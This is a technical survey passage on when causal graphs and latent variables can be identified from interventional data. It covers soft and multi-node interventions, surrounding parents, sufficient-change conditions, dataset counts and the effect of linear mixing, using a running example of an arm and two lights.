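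If we know which pairs of datasets share a target but have no undisturbed data, Varıcı and colleagues can still recover the graph under extra assumptions. Each variable must be a function of its parents plus independent noise, and the undisturbed density must be twice differentiable. Variables joined by an arrow must also stay dependent whatever other variables one conditions on, which is a weaker form of faithfulness. Their method compares datasets with different targets, whose scores differ in the coordinates of both targets and all their parents.

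In the chain, comparing a dataset that targets the arm with one that targets the first light changes coordinates 1 and 2. Any comparison that involves the second light changes all three. These results do not show whether the arm affects the first light or the reverse, or whether the arm also affects the second light directly, but independence tests can answer both questions. When an intervention sets the arm at random, the first light still depends on it, so the arm affects the first light. In the same dataset, the second light is independent of the arm given the first light, so the arm does not affect the second light directly.

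The conference paper's proof applies this last kind of test to a dataset that targets the possible child, here the second light. The test cannot work there, because a perfect intervention on the second light makes it independent of the arm whether or not the arm normally affects it. The test needs a dataset with a different target. With that correction, the weaker faithfulness assumption may not be necessary either, because each test holds the child's other parents fixed and would miss an arrow only if the parent made no difference to the child.

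### How strong was the assumption of known pairs?

Ng and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that, when each intervention acts on one variable, knowing which pairs of datasets share a target amounts to knowing the targets up to relabelling. This knowledge is substantial, but it doesn't make the problem trivial. An analyst who has one dataset per variable and knows that all the targets differ also knows them up to relabelling. But the two-variable theorem for that case needs a genericity condition, because this knowledge doesn't determine which variable is the cause. Known pairs help because they make it unnecessary to know the causal order.

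The uncoupled theorem shows that the distributions determine which datasets share a target if there are undisturbed data and the interventions meet the stronger discrepancy condition. In that case, knowing the pairs in advance mainly saves computation, by replacing n! searches with one. Without undisturbed data, the pairing can provide information that the distributions don't contain, as it does for the arm and the light.

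Ng and colleagues suggest that nonparametric proofs have needed known pairs partly because they rely on first derivatives of the latent log density. The uncoupled theorem also uses only first derivatives, but it uses an exhaustive search to make up for not knowing the pairs. Their own method uses derivatives up to the third order and needs neither known pairs nor an exhaustive search, but it restricts the latent mechanisms and requires many more datasets.

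They also set out three requirements for realistic data: a result should allow soft interventions, require no prior knowledge of targets or pairing, and allow an intervention to act on several variables at once. They judge that the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues meets none of these, and that the uncoupled theorem meets only the second. Even with the uncoupled theorem, the analyst must know that the experiments follow a regular design. If twenty datasets on ten variables include three that target the arm and only one that targets the light, no correct pairing exists.

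In the longer paper, Varıcı and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of dropping the assumption of known pairs is "not fully apparent" for single-variable interventions. They expect it to matter more when one intervention changes several variables, since two datasets can then share some of their targets but not others.

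## What is lost when interventions leave the parents' influence in place?

The nonparametric theorems so far rely on perfect interventions, which remove the parents' influence on the target. In many experiments, the interventions are soft, meaning the target keeps responding to its parents. Soft interventions can still reveal the whole causal graph, but they leave some variables mixed with their parents, and adding more soft interventions cannot separate them.

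### The loss with two variables

Take the arm Z₁ and the light Z₂, and a candidate model that returns Ẑ₁ = Z₁ and Ẑ₂ = Z₂ + cZ₁. Suppose an intervention gives the light the new mechanism p̃₂(z₂ | z₁). In the candidate's variables this becomes

q̃₂(ẑ₂ | ẑ₁) = p̃₂(ẑ₂ − cẑ₁ | ẑ₁)

This is also a valid mechanism for a light that responds to the arm, and the arm's mechanism is the same in both models. The candidate therefore explains every soft intervention with the right target and the right graph. This argument doesn't require linear mechanisms. If the mixing function can have any form, Ẑ₂ can be any smooth function of arm and light that increases steadily with brightness at each arm position and takes every real value.

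A perfect intervention on z₂ removes the influence of its parent z₁. This lets an analyst who knows the intervention is perfect rule out a candidate representation that keeps ẑ₁ = z₁ but replaces z₂ with ẑ₂ = z₂ + cz₁, where c ≠ 0. If the true mechanism after the intervention is p̃₂(z₂), the candidate's mechanism is p̃₂(ẑ₂ − cẑ₁), which still depends on ẑ₁ unless c = 0.

The mixing can make the arm seem to dim the light, as in the earlier example where nobody intervened on the light. Suppose that Z₂ = 2Z₁ + U₂ in undisturbed data and Z₂ = Z₁ + U₂ after somebody fits a weaker bulb. With c = −4, the coefficients of Z₁ become −2 and −3. The sign change does not come from a reversed scale, because a larger Ẑ₂ still means a brighter light at any given arm position. If the analyst knows that everything is linear, the coefficient changes by −1 whatever the value of c, but its starting value remains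 unknown.

The arrow itself is not lost. With c = −2, Ẑ₂ equals U₂ in the undisturbed data and is independent of the arm. But with the weaker bulb, Ẑ₂ = −Z₁ + U₂, so the candidate must still include an arrow to explain both datasets.

### Which parents can mix in

In larger graphs, a variable's children can limit the mixing. Adding a second light, Z₃, that responds only to the first extends the example to the chain Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃. If a candidate uses Ẑ₂ = Z₂ + cZ₁, the second light responds to Ẑ₂ − cẐ₁, so the candidate must include an extra arrow from the arm to the second light. If the true graph already has that arrow, the mixing requires no new arrow.

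A surrounding parent of a variable is a parent of it that is also a parent of every one of its children. Varıcı and colleagues introduced the idea in their 2023 work on linear mixing. The surrounding parents in three small graphs are:

| Graph | Z₁ | Z₂ | Z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z₁ → Z₂ | none | Z₁ | not in the graph |
| Chain Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃ | none | none | Z₂ |
| Complete graph: the chain plus Z₁ → Z₃ | none | Z₁ | Z₁ and Z₂ |

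If a variable has no children, all its parents surround it, because there is no child to violate the condition. Following the arrows forward from any parent eventually leads to a variable with parents but no children, so every graph with at least one arrow contains some ambiguity of this kind.

### What enough soft interventions can recover

Jin and Syrgkanis (2023), in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, prove that surrounding parents are the only ones that can mix in, given enough different soft interventions. Their Theorem 5 makes these assumptions:

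- The mixing function meets the same conditions as before, and all datasets share it and the causal graph.
- The datasets come in groups, one group for each latent variable. Within a group, only the mechanism of that variable differs, and it differs between any two datasets. The analyst knows the groups but not their targets.
- The densities are continuously differentiable, and the same latent states are possible in every dataset.
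- The mechanisms within each group satisfy a non-degeneracy condition, in both the true model and the candidate.

If a candidate fits all the datasets, its graph matches the true one up to the order of the variables, and each of its variables is a function of the corresponding true variable and that variable's surrounding parents. The theorem doesn't require faithfulness.

As in the proof for two perfect interventions, the ratio of the densities of two datasets in the same group involves only the target's mechanism. That mechanism now depends on the target's family, meaning the target and its parents. The ratio is the same function of the image in both models, so in the candidate model it also depends only on the target's family.

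Let r₂, …, r_K be the ratios of the first dataset in a group of K to each of the others, written in the candidate's variables. Differentiating with respect to a true variable Zᵢ outside the true family gives, for each k,

0 = Σ over ℓ in the candidate's family of (∂rₖ/∂ẑ_ℓ) · (∂ẑ_ℓ/∂zᵢ)

These are linear equations in the unknown derivatives ∂ẑ_ℓ/∂zᵢ. If there are as many independent equations as members of the candidate's family, every unknown is zero, so the whole candidate family is a function of the true family. The same argument works in the other direction. Jin and Syrgkanis go through the variables in causal order to show that the two graphs have the same arrows.

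The children matter in the last step because an estimated variable belongs to its own family and to the family of each of its children, so it can depend only on true variables that belong to all of these families. Those are the variable itself and its surrounding parents. In the chain, the families are {Z₁}, {Z₁, Z₂} and {Z₂, Z₃}. Ẑ₂ belongs to the last two, which share only Z₂. Ẑ₃ belongs only to the last, so it can mix the two lights, Z₂ and Z₃.

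The larger design improves on one soft intervention per variable, which can leave each variable mixed with all its ancestors even in linear models, as *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) summarises. In the chain, it isolates Z₂ completely and removes Z₁ from the mixture in Ẑ₃.

The theorem allows the possible latent states to fill only part of the space, but its proof uses zero derivatives to conclude that one variable is a function of others. This step can fail when the set of states has an awkward shape, such as the C-shaped region discussed earlier. It is safer to assume that the set is a product of intervals.

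### How many datasets does the theorem need?

The non-degeneracy condition concerns a matrix of the ratios' derivatives, with one row for each ratio and one column for each member of the target's family. The printed definition requires full row rank, meaning that the rows are linearly independent. But the proof requires the rank to equal the number of columns, which is m + 1 for a target with m parents.

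The difference matters because the theorem is false under the printed condition. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be independent. Z₁ follows N(0, 1) in one of the first group's two datasets and N(1, 1) in the other, and Z₂ does the same in the second group. A candidate with Ẑ₁ = Z₁, Ẑ₂ = Z₂ + Z₁ and an arrow from Ẑ₁ to Ẑ₂ fits all four datasets. Each group provides one ratio with a nonzero derivative, and a single nonzero row always has full row rank, so the candidate meets the printed condition although its graph is wrong. It fails the stronger condition, which requires rank 2 for a variable with one parent.

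The printed wording would also forbid more than m + 2 datasets in a group, since at most m + 1 rows of that length can be independent. The likely cause is a transposed matrix, because the proof puts the derivatives of each ratio in a column. In the version published in 2024, *Learning Linear Causal Representations from General Environments*, Jin and Syrgkanis move the nonparametric theorems to an appendix, where the proof still relies on the larger rank.

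With the corrected condition, a variable with m parents needs at least m + 2 datasets. The total is twice the number of variables plus the number of arrows:

- five datasets for Z₁ → Z₂
- eight for the chain
- nine for the complete three-variable graph

If all groups share one undisturbed dataset, which the proof permits, these totals fall to four, six and seven. An analyst who doesn't know the graph has to allow for up to n − 1 parents per variable. For ten variables, the analyst would need 110 datasets in separate groups or 101 with a shared undisturbed one, compared with 20 for pairs of perfect interventions.

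Jin and Syrgkanis prove that, for some graphs, the number of soft interventions needed grows with the square of n when each intervention targets one variable, even if the mechanisms and the mixing are linear. But Varıcı and colleagues show that when the mixing is linear and the mechanisms are sufficiently nonlinear, one soft intervention per variable gives the same result as Theorem 5.

The datasets must also differ in the right way. Suppose the light normally follows Z₂ = 2Z₁ + U₂ with standard normal noise. One intervention adds 1 to its brightness, and another reduces the coefficient from 2 to 1. The logarithms of the undisturbed density divided by each new density are

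added brightness: 2z₁ − z₂ + 1/2
weaker response: z₁z₂ − (3/2)z₁²

Their gradients are (2, −1) and (z₂ − 3z₁, z₁), which are linearly independent except on the line z₂ = z₁. The condition allows this exception, so these two interventions plus undisturbed data are enough to satisfy it for the light. If every intervention changed only the noise, each ratio would depend only on z₂ − 2z₁. All gradients would then be multiples of (2, −1), and the condition would fail however many datasets were collected.

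### Why more data cannot remove the mixing

Theorem 6 of Jin and Syrgkanis shows that the remaining ambiguity is unavoidable in this setting. For any latent causal model and any collection of datasets that meet the conditions of Theorem 5, another model with the same graph also meets them and fits the data equally well. Each variable in this other model depends on all the surrounding parents of the corresponding true variable.

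The construction generalises Z₂ + cZ₁ by adding to each variable a multiple of each of its surrounding parents. Any variable that surrounds a parent of Zⱼ is also a parent of Zⱼ, so the new versions of Zⱼ and its parents are an invertible linear function of the old ones. Every mechanism therefore carries over to the new variables and changes between datasets exactly when the original does. The derivatives in the non-degeneracy condition are multiplied by an invertible matrix, which leaves the rank unchanged.

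The result holds even if the analyst knows the graph, and assuming faithfulness doesn't help either. Faithfulness requires that a finite list of dependencies not vanish, and a small enough amount of mixing preserves them all. In the two-variable example, faithfulness in the undisturbed data excludes only c = −2, the value that makes Ẑ₂ independent of the arm, so values such as c = −1.9 and c = −4 are still allowed.

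Jin and Syrgkanis illustrate the size of the loss with a linear model of five variables. They measure how far each estimated direction is from the true one, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means the two are at right angles. The errors were about 0.003 for the two variables without surrounding parents and 0.10, 0.41 and 0.99 for the other three, so one estimate bore almost no resemblance to the true variable. When they counted only the part of each estimate that lay outside the mixture the theory permits, no error exceeded 0.014, which shows that the algorithm had done what the theory allows.

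### Almost perfect interventions

The theorems for soft and perfect interventions differ sharply, even though a soft intervention can be arbitrarily close to a perfect one. Suppose an intervention leaves only a faint response, Z₂ = εZ₁ + U₂. With c = 1, the candidate describes the same data with Ẑ₂ = (1 + ε)Z₁ + U₂. This is an acceptable soft intervention for every ε, including ε = 0, where the actual intervention completely removes Z₁'s influence on Z₂.

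So even data from a perfect intervention don't remove the ambiguity if the analyst knows only that the intervention was soft. Knowing that the light's response to the arm is zero identifies the light, because it restricts the candidates. Approximate knowledge can also help. If the analyst knows that everything is linear and that the remaining coefficient lies between −ε and ε, the candidate's coefficient must lie in the same range. The two coefficients then differ by at most 2ε, so |c| is at most 2ε when the scales of the arm and light are fixed.

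Wrongly treating a soft intervention as perfect has the opposite effect. Suppose that Z₂ = Z₁ + V under two interventions on the light, with V drawn from N(0, 1) in one and N(1, 1) in the other. An analyst who assumes perfect interventions will recover Z₂ − Z₁ instead of Z₂, because Z₂ − Z₁ is independent of the arm in both datasets. The fit is exact, so the analyst cannot detect the error from the data. If the coefficients on Z₁ were instead 1 and 1/2, no combination Z₂ + cZ₁ would be uncorrelated with the arm in both datasets, and the analyst could tell that something was wrong. An analyst can thus use a second intervention to detect an incomplete cut, but only if the two interventions leave different coefficients on Z₁.

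### Soft interventions in the laboratory

Many genetic interventions leave the parents' influence in place. RNA interference destroys messenger RNA, which carries a gene's instructions, after the cell has made it. The amount that remains still depends on how strongly other genes stimulated its production. Ng and colleagues also list CRISPR activation, which raises a gene's activity without disconnecting it from its normal regulators.

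A reagent that completely disables its target in some cells but fails in others can act as a soft intervention on the population. The dataset then combines cells whose target no longer responds to its regulators with cells whose target still does. Jin and Syrgkanis note that work in single-cell genomics suggests real interventions are sometimes such mixtures of hard and soft, and that some even reverse an arrow. A reversed arrow is a more serious problem for Theorem 5, which requires all datasets to share one graph.

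One way to obtain several soft interventions on one gene is to use the same reagent at several strengths. This can be enough for a gene with one regulator. If knockdown multiplies the activity 2Z₁ + U₂ by a constant, undisturbed cells and two different strengths satisfy the non-degeneracy condition. But if a gene has several regulators that affect only its average activity, its distribution depends on them through that one average at every strength. The gradients then span at most two dimensions, and even two regulators require three. The experimenter would also need perturbations that change the gene's response to individual regulators, for instance by altering the site where one of them binds.

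The remaining ambiguity limits how far one can interpret a fitted model. *Interpretable Causal Representation Learning for Biological Data in the Pathway Space* (2025) describes a model of perturbed cells that estimates each perturbation's latent target and soft effect, as well as the strength of the causal interactions. But soft interventions alone don't determine the strength of an arrow from a surrounding parent, or even whether the parent raises or lowers its child's value. An estimate of that strength therefore depends on the other assumptions used to choose among the models that fit.

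Under the conditions of Theorem 5, a user can still rely on the graph and on every variable without surrounding parents. The mixed variables can also be compared across scenes in which the estimated surrounding parents have the same values. The true parents then have the same values too, so differences in the estimated variable come from the true variable alone. In the two-variable example, the encoder correctly ranks the light's brightness across images with the arm in the same position, apart from a possible reversal of the whole scale. Its estimates can't be used to compare brightness between images with different arm positions.

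### Assumptions that remove the ambiguity

One remedy is to combine soft and perfect interventions. Suppose the soft interventions have identified everything up to surrounding parents, and the analyst also has one dataset from a known perfect intervention on a mixed variable. Then the estimated variable cannot depend on the parents, by the quantile argument from the proof for known targets. Only variables with surrounding parents need this extra dataset, so in the chain only the second light does.

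*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* describes a 2026 result that uses a similar idea for linear Gaussian latent models. The coefficients and noise distributions vary with an observed context, and the causal influences vanish in one reference condition. With enough variation between contexts, the latent variables are identifiable up to order and scale. In the arm and light example, the true coefficient is 0 in the reference condition, so the candidate's coefficient, 0 + c, must also be 0, which means c = 0. Assuming such a condition provides the same kind of knowledge as a perfect intervention, but only if the influences really vanish there.

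Restricting the mechanisms doesn't necessarily help. Ng and colleagues assume additive noise, but the variables they recover remain mixed with surrounding parents. Assumptions about the range of the variables can remove the mixing if g is polynomial, as the earlier result on rectangular supports shows, but that result doesn't extend to a general g. If brightness always lies between 0 and 1, an encoder can stretch the middle of that range by an amount that depends on the arm while keeping both ends fixed. The support then stays rectangular even though the arm and the light remain mixed.

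## What if several mechanisms change at once?

The theorems so far for a general mixing function assume that each intervention changes the mechanism of a single latent variable, but an experimenter can rarely be sure of that. Jin and Syrgkanis point out that the latent variables are unknown until they have been learned from data, so it is unclear how anyone could intervene on exactly one of them. In the running example, lowering the supply voltage would dim both lights and slow the arm's motor. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* gives the example of genetic perturbations, which often affect genes other than their target.

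The density-ratio method does not detect when several mechanisms change at once. Suppose interventions set the arm and the light independently at random in both datasets of a coupled pair, drawing each from N(0, 1) in the first dataset and from N(1, 1) in the second. The log-ratio of the second density to the first is z₁ + z₂ − 1, so the method returns the sum of arm and light as if it were one latent variable.

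Another kind of theorem makes no assumption about what each intervention does. Any number of mechanisms may change between two environments, and the analyst does not need to know the intervention targets or how environments are paired. The theorem instead requires the environments to differ from one another in enough ways.

### What second derivatives reveal

In a Markov network, two variables are neighbours if they stay dependent given all the others. For smooth positive densities, ∂² log p/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ is zero everywhere exactly when Zᵢ and Zⱼ are not neighbours. In the chain Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃ of the arm and two lights, no mechanism contains both z₁ and z₃, so Z₁ and Z₃ are not neighbours and the network is Z₁ – Z₂ – Z₃.

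Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions*, build on this fact without assuming a form for the mixing function or the mechanisms. Let Lᵤ be the log density of the latent variables in environment u minus their log density in a reference environment. At each latent state, list these derivatives of Lᵤ:

- the first derivative in each variable
- the second derivative in each variable
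- the mixed second derivative for each pair of neighbours

With n variables and e pairs of neighbours, the list is a vector with 2n + e entries. The sufficient-change condition requires 2n + e environments whose vectors are linearly independent, in addition to the reference environment. The chain therefore needs 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 9 environments.

The proof turns this variation into equations. Lᵤ is the same function of the image in the true model and in any candidate that fits, because the determinant cancels. Take two candidate variables, Ẑₖ and Ẑₗ, that are not neighbours in the candidate's network. Differentiating Lᵤ with respect to both gives zero in every environment, so by the chain rule

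0 = Σᵢ (∂²Lᵤ/∂zᵢ²) · aᵢbᵢ + Σ over neighbours i, j of (∂²Lᵤ/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ) · (aᵢbⱼ + aⱼbᵢ) + Σᵢ (∂Lᵤ/∂zᵢ) · cᵢ

Here aᵢ = ∂zᵢ/∂ẑₖ, bᵢ = ∂zᵢ/∂ẑₗ and cᵢ = ∂²zᵢ/∂ẑₖ∂ẑₗ. The products aᵢbᵢ, the sums aᵢbⱼ + aⱼbᵢ and the cᵢ are 2n + e unknowns that don't vary between environments. The condition supplies as many independent equations, so all the unknowns are zero. It follows that aᵢbᵢ = 0 for every variable and aᵢbⱼ = 0 for every pair of neighbours. (If aᵢbⱼ were not zero, aᵢbᵢ = 0 would force bᵢ = 0, and the sum would then reduce to aᵢbⱼ.)

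These constraints apply only to pairs that are not neighbours in the candidate's network. If all of a candidate's variables are neighbours, none of the constraints apply and the candidate can mix all the true variables, so the theorem requires a candidate with the fewest edges. Invertibility guarantees that a candidate's variables can be numbered so that, at some state, each Zᵢ responds to its counterpart Ẑᵢ. If Z₁ and Z₂ were neighbours but Ẑ₁ and Ẑ₂ were not, one of the true variables could not respond to its counterpart, which contradicts this numbering. Every candidate therefore contains all the true edges, and a candidate with the fewest edges contains no others.

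The same equations limit the mixing. Each estimated variable is a function of the true variable and its "intimate neighbours", which are the neighbours that are also neighbours of all its other neighbours. In the chain, the first light's two neighbours, the arm and the second light, are not neighbours of each other, so the first light is recovered separately. The arm and the second light each remain mixed with the first light. A larger graph does not necessarily mean more mixing, and Zhang, Xie and colleagues give a six-variable example in which five variables are recovered separately. A variable with parents but no children normally stays mixed, because its parents are neighbours of one another.

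### How much has to change?

Changes in noise alone are not enough, and the variables' responses to their parents have to change as well. Suppose each variable zᵢ is a fixed function fᵢ of its parents plus normal noise, and only the means and variances of the noise differ between environments. Then Lᵤ is a constant plus a weighted sum of two fixed functions per variable, zᵢ − fᵢ and (zᵢ − fᵢ)², so the vectors span at most 2n dimensions. That is too few whenever the graph has an arrow. For the chain, they span at most six of the eight dimensions, however many datasets the analyst collects.

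A linear Gaussian latent model can satisfy the condition. The chain has eight parameters: two coefficients, three noise variances and three noise means. If all eight vary freely, nine environments are enough to satisfy the condition at every latent state, barring coincidental parameter values. If the means stay at zero, only five parameters vary and the condition fails.

When the condition holds, it rules out the spurious ICA solution without any perfect intervention. Zhang, Xie and colleagues prove that if the true graph has an arrow, no encoder with independent outputs in every environment can fit the data. This corollary also needs two assumptions, together weaker than faithfulness, that connect the network to the graph. They exclude cancellations like the one in the model Z₂ = Z₁ + U₂ and Z₃ = Z₁ + Z₂ + U₃ with standard normal noise. There, the arrow from Z₁ to Z₂ contributes 1 to their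 mixed derivative and their shared child contributes −1, so the two are not neighbours in the network despite the arrow.

Without such cancellations, the Markov network is the moral graph, which drops the arrowheads and adds an edge between any two parents of a common child. Many edge directions therefore remain undetermined. Mixed second derivatives are symmetric in the two variables, so whether they are zero doesn't depend on which variable is the cause. The chain, the reversed chain and the fork Z₁ ← Z₂ → Z₃ all have the same network. The collider Z₁ → Z₂ ← Z₃ and the complete graph on three variables both give a triangle.

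For two variables, no method could do better in this setting. If every mechanism can change arbitrarily between environments, a model in which the light moves the arm fits all the datasets together, just as it fits a single one. Single-variable interventions excluded this model because they allowed only one factor to change. Recovering the causal direction when several mechanisms change at once requires assumptions that restrict the mechanisms.

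### What third derivatives add

Ng and colleagues restrict the latent mechanisms to additive Gaussian noise, Zᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ) + Uᵢ, where the function fᵢ and the distribution of the noise Uᵢ may differ between environments. They prove a similar theorem for heteroscedastic noise, whose standard deviation also depends on the parents. The mixing function is as general as before, so only the latent model is parametric.

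Under additive Gaussian noise, a variable without children appears only in its own mechanism, which is quadratic in that variable. Let Z₁ be standard normal and Z₂ = Z₁² + U₂, with U₂ standard normal. Then

∂² log p/∂z₂² = −1
∂² log p/∂z₁² = −1 + 2z₂ − 6z₁²

The curvature of the log density is constant in the direction of the effect, z₂, but not in the direction of the cause, z₁. The third derivative is therefore zero in z₂, while in z₁ it is −12z₁. If the response were linear, both third derivatives would be zero.

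The theorem has two sufficient-change conditions, which must hold for the full set of variables and for every subset that contains all its members' ancestors. One is the condition of Zhang, Xie and colleagues. The other requires linear independence for a longer list, which adds these third derivatives of the log density:

- ∂³/∂zᵢ³ for each variable with children
- ∂³/∂zᵢ²∂zⱼ for neighbours with i < j, if Zᵢ has children
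- ∂³/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ∂zₖ for each triangle in the network

For the chain, numbered in causal order, this adds ∂³/∂z₁³, ∂³/∂z₂³, ∂³/∂z₁²∂z₂ and ∂³/∂z₂²∂z₃ to the previous eight entries, making 12 in total, so the condition needs at least 13 environments. The same datasets can be used for both conditions. The paper's general formula gives 14 because it also counts ∂³/∂z₂²∂z₁, which is always zero here.

That derivative can be nonzero when the noise is heteroscedastic, and so can ∂³/∂z₃²∂z₂. Both appear in the equation that the proof uses, but the printed condition omits them. Including them raises the number of environments for the chain to 15.

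If these conditions and faithfulness hold, and the densities are smooth and positive everywhere, the whole graph is identified up to the order of the variables. Each estimated variable is a function of the true variable and its surrounding parents.

To see why, take a variable Ẑₗ that has no children in the candidate model. Its third derivative is zero in every environment. On the true side, the chain rule again gives a sum over the listed derivatives, in which ∂³Lᵤ/∂zᵢ³ has coefficient (∂zᵢ/∂ẑₗ)³. Linear independence makes this coefficient zero for every true variable that has children. In the chain, neither the arm nor the first light can depend on Ẑₗ, so Ẑₗ must correspond to the second light.

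A childless variable's neighbours in the Markov network are its parents, so its arrows are now known. The algorithm sets the second light aside and repeats the search on the other two variables, where the first light is now childless. Removing one variable at a time recovers the whole graph in n − 1 rounds. If several variables are childless at once, they are never neighbours in the network, so the algorithm doesn't mistake one for a parent of another.

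In the chain, this separates the arm from the first light, and only the second light stays mixed. In the collider, second derivatives don't separate any variables, while the stronger theorem recovers both causes individually and leaves only their common effect mixed. In an April 2026 revision, Ng and colleagues withdrew their claim that their result was stronger than Jin and Syrgkanis's. Both results recover the same things, but Ng and colleagues don't need single-variable interventions or known groups of datasets.

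The restriction on the latent model is substantial. With logistic noise, for example, the proof fails because the log density of a childless variable has a nonzero third derivative. Ng and colleagues leave relaxing the Gaussian assumption to future work. The functions also cannot be linear in every environment, since all the third derivatives would then be zero.

The number of environments required can also grow quickly. A chain of ten variables needs 48 environments, and a complete graph on ten variables needs more than 200, because it contains 120 triangles.

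### Fewer datasets when the mixing is linear

If X = GZ for an unknown matrix G, far fewer environments are enough. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* allows general mechanisms and unknown sets of targets. It assumes that a variable receives the same new mechanism in every environment where it is targeted, so the change in the score function is the sum of the changes that the separate interventions would cause.

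Suppose three datasets come from interventions on different pairs of variables: the arm and the first light, the two lights, and the arm and the second light. Adding the score changes from the two datasets that involve the arm and subtracting the change from the dataset that involves only the lights gives twice the change from an intervention on the arm alone. The analyst doesn't know the targets, so the algorithm tries integer combinations until the combined score change always points in one direction. If the mixing is linear and a further condition rules out coincidences, this identifies a single target without parents.

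The method needs n + 1 datasets, one without interventions and n from interventions whose sets of targets are linearly independent. With soft interventions, it recovers each variable up to its ancestors. With perfect interventions and additive noise, it recovers the variables up to order and scale. It also recovers the graph if variables joined by an arrow never become independent given other variables. In the worst case, the computation needed for the search grows at least exponentially with n.

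Jin and Syrgkanis let every mechanism change in every dataset, but they assume the latent model is linear. They also assume that at most one noise term is normal and that no two have the same distribution. Linear ICA can then recover the noise terms in each dataset as linear functions of X, and because their distributions differ, we can match them across datasets.

If the light's coefficient on the arm is 2 in one dataset and 1 in another, its noise terms are proportional to Z₂ − 2Z₁ and Z₂ − Z₁. These span a two-dimensional space, while the arm's noise is always a multiple of Z₁. In general, a variable's noise terms span a space whose dimension is one more than the variable's number of parents. With n sufficiently varied datasets, Jin and Syrgkanis recover the graph and each variable up to mixing with its surrounding parents. Changing every mechanism at once therefore requires fewer datasets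 than single-variable soft interventions, which can require on the order of n².

### When does a logarithmic number suffice?

Some linear results need fewer datasets than there are variables. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) exploits some latent variables having zero variance after an intervention. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) proves that, under linear mixing, a linear latent model and its unknown intervention targets can be identified from a number of environments proportional to log n.

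Their interventions hold the targets constant. For any two variables, each must be held constant in some dataset where the other varies. Five interventional datasets are enough for ten lights, because five datasets form ten pairs and each light can be held constant in a different pair. Four lights are then constant in each dataset, so its observations fill only the six-dimensional space spanned by the other lights' columns of G.

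Each light varies in three of the five datasets, and no other light varies in the same three. The corresponding spaces therefore intersect in a single line, which gives that light's column of G up to scale. The analyst doesn't need to know the targets in advance, because the dimensions of all the intersections show how many lights vary in each combination of datasets, and this determines the targets up to relabelling.

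Lee and colleagues infer the arrows from two undisturbed datasets with different noise levels. They require the ratio between a variable's noise variances in the two datasets to be different for each variable. The noise terms are then the only full set of linear combinations of the latent variables, up to scale, that are uncorrelated in both datasets. If one of them is Z₂ − 2Z₁, there is an arrow from Z₁ to Z₂. This step needs no assumption about the shape of the noise distribution.

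So ten variables require seven datasets in total, and a thousand require fifteen. For three variables there is no saving. The table gives the smallest number of datasets that each result requires for a chain.

| Source | Mixing | Latent model | 3 variables | 10 variables | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xie and colleagues | General | General | 9 | 30 | Markov network; variables up to intimate neighbours |
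| Ng and colleagues | General | Additive Gaussian noise | 13 | 48 | Graph; variables up to surrounding parents |
| *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* | Linear | General | 4 | 11 | Ancestral relations; variables up to ancestors |
| Jin and Syrgkanis | Linear | Linear, non-Gaussian | 3 | 10 | Graph; variables up to surrounding parents |
| Lee and colleagues | Linear | Linear | 5 | 7 | Graph and variables, up to order and scale |

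Lee and colleagues note that a logarithmic number of interventions is necessary even when researchers observe the variables and know the targets, so this number is the best possible. But so few are enough only if the interventions hold their targets exactly constant. If an intervention draws them at random instead, the observations still fill all n dimensions, leaving no smaller spaces to intersect. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* proves that such random interventions cannot guarantee identification when the target sets meet only the pairwise requirement.

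Linear mixing is just as important, because Buchholz and colleagues' earlier counterexample shows that such interventions are not enough when the mixing is general.

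## What if the number of latent variables is unknown or they share hidden causes?

Nearly all the theorems so far assume that the analyst knows the number of latent variables, n, and that no further hidden cause acts on two of them. Either assumption can fail without the analyst noticing. In the running example, a fluctuating supply voltage could both shift the arm and dim the light.

### Where the proofs use these assumptions

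The proofs compare the true model with a candidate through the change-of-variables formula, which uses a determinant that exists only if both models have the same number of latent variables. This requirement is not very restrictive if the mixing function is exact and noise-free, because the number of latent variables, n, can then in principle be determined from the data. A smooth one-to-one function of n real variables produces images that lie on an n-dimensional surface within the space of all images. An encoder with fewer than n outputs cannot be both continuous and one-to-one on that surface. If it has more than n, its outputs fill only a lower-dimensional part of the output space, so they cannot have a positive density there. This argument fails with sensor noise, because noisy images no longer lie on the surface, and a latent variable with a faint effect is hard to tell from noise.

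The assumption about hidden causes matters because the proofs rely on an intervention changing only one factor of the density. Suppose the voltage affects both the arm Z₁ and the light Z₂, with no arrow between them. Without an intervention, the density still factors as p(z₁) · p(z₂ | z₁), and the second factor depends on z₁ because the arm's position gives information about the voltage and hence the brightness. If somebody sets the arm at random, its position no longer gives that information and p(z₂ | z₁) becomes p(z₂), so intervening on the arm alone changes both factors.

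### Recovering only the graph

*Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, by Yibo Jiang and Bryon Aragam, recovers only the graph but doesn't require knowing the number of hidden variables. It assumes a measurement model, in which each observed variable is a noisy function of some of the hidden variables and no observed variable affects another. The analyst has data collected without intervention and data from one perfect intervention on each hidden variable, but doesn't know which variable each intervention targets. Two interventions may produce the same distribution of observations, and the analyst then sees only one of them, so counting datasets doesn't give the number of hidden variables.

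The method uses only which pairs of observed variables are dependent in each dataset. It needs three assumptions about the graph:

- Two observed variables are independent only if the graph implies it. This is a weak form of faithfulness. For ten observed variables it concerns 45 pairs in each dataset, while full faithfulness also covers each pair given every subset of the others, which makes more than 11,000 statements.
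- If the graph implies that two hidden variables are independent in some dataset, it also implies this for at least one observed child of each.
- The graph is "maximal", meaning that any further arrow would change the pattern of dependence or break one of the other assumptions.

An example with four sensors in place of the camera shows how the recovery works. The arm affects both lights, and the first light affects the second. Sensor 1 records the arm's position, sensor 2 records the first light, and sensor 3 records the second. Sensor 4 is a photocell near the first light. The arm can shade this photocell, so it responds to both the arm and the first light. The table lists the largest groups of sensors that are all dependent on one another.

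| Target (unknown to the analyst) | Groups of dependent sensors |
|---|---|
| None | {1, 2, 3, 4} |
| Arm | {1, 2, 3, 4} |
| First light | {1, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4} |
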